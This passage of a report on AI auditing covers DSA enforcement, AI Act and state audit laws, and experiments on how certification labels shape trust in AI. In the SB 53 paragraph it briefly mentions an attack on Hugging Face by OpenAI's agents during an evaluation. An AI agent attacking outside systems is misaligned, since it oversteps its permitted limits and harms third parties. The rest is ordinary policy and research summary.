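The Commission's own investigations led to changes that users are more likely to notice. TikTok made binding commitments to label ads more clearly and to provide a searchable public archive of them (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). Meta has since promised easier ways to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EY's 2024 audit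 of Facebook is unlikely to have prompted Meta's promises, because EY declined to give an opinion on several subjects, including reporting and complaints.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose AI

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which means the chatbot's search function must undergo independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply (Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

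Other laws deal with the models themselves, and they mostly stop short of requiring an outside audit:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, but lets them do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice asks its signatories to use independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.
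- California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. Its duty to report incidents is also narrow. As Goyal and colleagues note, it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that arise outside an evaluation.
- Illinois has gone furthest. From January 1, 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)).

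The Illinois audits will check whether developers comply, so the audits' value will depend heavily on what developers have to comply with, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

### Compliance without a measured gain

None of these laws has yet been shown to improve outcomes. The natural test of Local Law 144 is whether impact ratios rise from one yearly audit to the next. Gerchick and colleagues tried this, but found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to cover the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new applicants. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers or auditors had also erased the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

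The law did change at least one employer's behaviour. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere. As in Amsterdam, whether applicants gained depends on how fair whatever replaced the tools is, and the law doesn't require an audit of human decisions.

The European reports don't fill the gap, because they assess whether platforms meet their legal duties and, as Scott and Jahangir point out, don't address whether users are safe. A positive opinion is weak evidence even of compliance when the auditor has done little testing.

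Researchers and auditors could collect better evidence. Many employers use the same tool in several cities, so researchers with access to their records could compare impact ratios for jobs in New York and elsewhere, before and after July 2023. This comparison would understate the law's effect if vendors fixed their tools for every customer at once. In Europe, auditors could run the same test accounts every year and publish how often accounts posing as minors saw prohibited ads. The Commission has begun evaluating the DSA and is asking the public for evidence (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

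## Experiments and surveys on trust

Researchers have tested whether audits make people trust AI systems more by describing AI products with and without a label or certificate and asking people how much they trust each one. Labels often raise trust in products that people have only read about. Once people have used a product, its performance matters more than the label.

### Labels on imaginary systems

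In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one everyday use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label that auditors award after checking a service against 35 criteria, and rated both systems again as if they had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes system and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the everyday one.

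Participants rated the systems before and after reading a description of the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group rated the systems twice without the description, so something other than the label may have caused some of the rise in ratings.

Three later experiments avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants, chosen at random. In the first two, from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, an invented program that decides who gets an interview. The third added other invented programs, including one that recommends music. The table gives the increase in average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with people who saw no label.

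| Participants | Label | Belief that the system is competent | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| The same experiment | With seven principles of trustworthy AI | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

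The label raised trust in every experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same simple label on the same imaginary program raised trust twice as much in the second experiment as in the first. The third experiment had the best sample and found a much smaller effect, but its participants were also told explicitly when a program had no certificate. Companies seldom announce that, so part of the difference in trust between labelled and unlabelled programs may come from a notice that shoppers wouldn't normally see.

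In the third experiment, people who saw a labelled program also rated an unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower on competence than people who saw no labels did. The lower rating is useful if the unlabelled program is worse, but misleading if the program is good and its maker just couldn't afford an audit.

### When a certificate makes no difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. Each of four groups got a different adviser: an AI with no assurance, an AI certified by the well-known German inspection body TÜV, an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, or a certified human.

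| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance. The results are consistent with certification raising trust by at most about 0.1 points. Investments varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a real increase of up to about €12,000 for the verified adviser. The assurances did make people more confident that they understood the adviser, which could make them less careful.

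The wording may explain why this certificate had less effect on trust than the MyJob label. Participants read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", whereas the MyJob label came with a statement that experts had checked the product against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the caveat made the difference, people responded sensibly to an honest description. But the caveat can't be the whole explanation, because the third group read that the adviser had been proven to function correctly, and its trust was no higher.

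Who issues a seal also matters. An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. An unknown auditor may therefore need to earn a reputation before its approval affects anyone's trust. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

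Official approval seems to matter more in medicine. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults and found that they were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if it performed better, had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, or had a national or local certificate.

Another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, compared the effects of regulatory approval and performance. Telling people that a regulator had approved a device multiplied the odds that they intended to use it by 1.73, which would raise a 50% share to about 63%. High rather than low performance multiplied the odds by 1.59, so approval mattered at least as much as performance. Approval also cut the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%, and patients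 who skip a second opinion lose a chance to catch the device's mistakes.

Public participation is harder to assess. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that giving feedback to an AI system affected people's trust in it and how accurate they thought it was. But giving feedback yourself is different from hearing that other people helped to design the system. Researchers could test the effect of hearing this by giving all participants the same chatbot and telling a random half that a thousand members of the public had written its principles.

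### From stated trust to reliance

People may say they trust a system and still ignore its advice. To measure reliance, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's answer and then ask for a final decision. The *switch rate*, one of the measures in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is how often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

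*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, varied both whether an AI system was certified and how good it actually was. The 644 online participants used the system to identify bacterial infestation. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised the study, people trusted the certified system more than the uncertified one before using it (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After use, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and certification no longer had a direct effect. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, which lowered their trust.

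Certification also led people to follow correct advice more often, especially from the unreliable system. A label that made people accept everything would have the same effect, so this result alone doesn't show better judgement. For example, if an AI gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, a user might accept 56 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones without a label, and 72 and 14 with one. Under-reliance (rejecting correct answers) would fall from 30% to 10%, but over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) would rise from 40% to 70%, so a study has to report both.

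In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people information about the quality of AI systems instead of a seal. Over ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Participants who knew nothing about the systems' quality used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were.

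Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were bad. One group saw both of the study's quality measures, the system's accuracy and the quality of its data. Even this group delegated only about 58% of its decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and it lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Good information can evidently help people choose between systems without getting them to use the good ones enough.

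### Faults and repairs

In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, accuracy scores exposed the weak systems, yet people delegated about as many decisions as before and chose better systems. This is evidence against a worry developers may have, that an audit that reports faults will put people off AI altogether. The paper also cites research finding that prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants and improved hygiene. Grades can do this because dirty restaurants get bad grades, whereas a certificate displayed only by those that pass gives customers little information about the rest.

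A fault that people experience themselves probably damages trust more. After investing, participants in Tausch and colleagues' study learned that their adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This result affected their trust far more than the adviser's certificate had. An unfavourable market could also have caused the loss, so it didn't prove that the adviser was faulty.

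Trust may recover slowly. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes an experiment in which an AI's advice got worse for a while and then improved, but people's trust did not return to its original level. The researchers also told some participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice, but this made them perform worse.

Those participants had to notice the improvement for themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted to news of a repair. To test that, researchers could tell all participants that an audit had found a chatbot giving wrong voting deadlines in 10% of its answers. One group would hear nothing more, a second would hear that the developer said it had fixed the problem, and a third would hear that the auditor had tested the chatbot again and found errors in 1% of answers. If the second and third groups trusted the chatbot equally, the auditor's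 retest would have raised trust no more than the developer's claim did.

### Whom the public wants to test AI

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% thought the government should and 37% thought each company should. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one kind of tester.

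Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In the same poll, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

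Gallup also found that 80% of respondents wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is stronger evidence of public support than approval of safety reviews in a question that mentions no trade-off.

People who trust AI may still want outsiders to audit it. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) surveyed people about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Those with less trust in AI or in law enforcement were more likely to want a ban, but trust made no significant difference to support for mandatory audits.

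These polls do not show what people would count as independent. Participants interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues thought auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify, a standard that many paid AI assessors would not meet.

### When a label makes trust better placed

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises three ways Lee and See distinguished of judging whether trust is well placed. *Calibration* is how well trust matches the system's abilities, *resolution* is how far trust changes when those abilities change, and *specificity* is how far trust depends on the particular system and situation. A single seal of approval on a chatbot could raise trust in both its recipes and its voting deadlines, even if the chatbot gets only the recipes right.

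A label that raises trust equally in good and bad systems may do no good at all. Imagine that people get 75% of answers right by themselves. Half of the AI systems on the market are good and give 90% correct answers, while the other half give 60%. If people follow the AI a fixed share of the time, whatever its answer, the results are:

| | How often people follow good systems | How often they follow bad ones | Correct final answers |
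|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| A label on every system | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| A label on good systems only | 70% | 50% | 76.5% |
| The same, with less trust in unlabelled systems | 70% | 40% | 77.3% |

Labelling every system raises trust but leaves people no better off, because the extra mistakes from bad systems cancel out the benefit from good ones. If 70% of the systems were bad, the same label would reduce the share of correct answers from 72% to 70.8%. In both cases, the label would look successful in a survey that measured only trust.

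This could happen even if the auditors were honest. The Digital Trust Label's criteria include encrypted data and equal treatment of users, so a program could meet them and still be poor at diagnosing disease. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label can also lose its meaning if auditors award it too easily. *AI Certification* warns that certification commonly fails when companies display the symbol without practising what it stands for.

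An experiment that assigns labels at random shows how strongly people react to them. Whether that reaction helps depends on which products would actually earn the label, so a more useful study would start with real audits. Auditors could examine 40 medical or financial products and label those that pass, while a separate team measured each product's accuracy on new cases. People would then use the products for several weeks, with a random half of the participants seeing the labels. If the labels help people judge when to trust a product, those who see them should follow more of the correct advice without following more of the wrong advice, and should get more final answers right.
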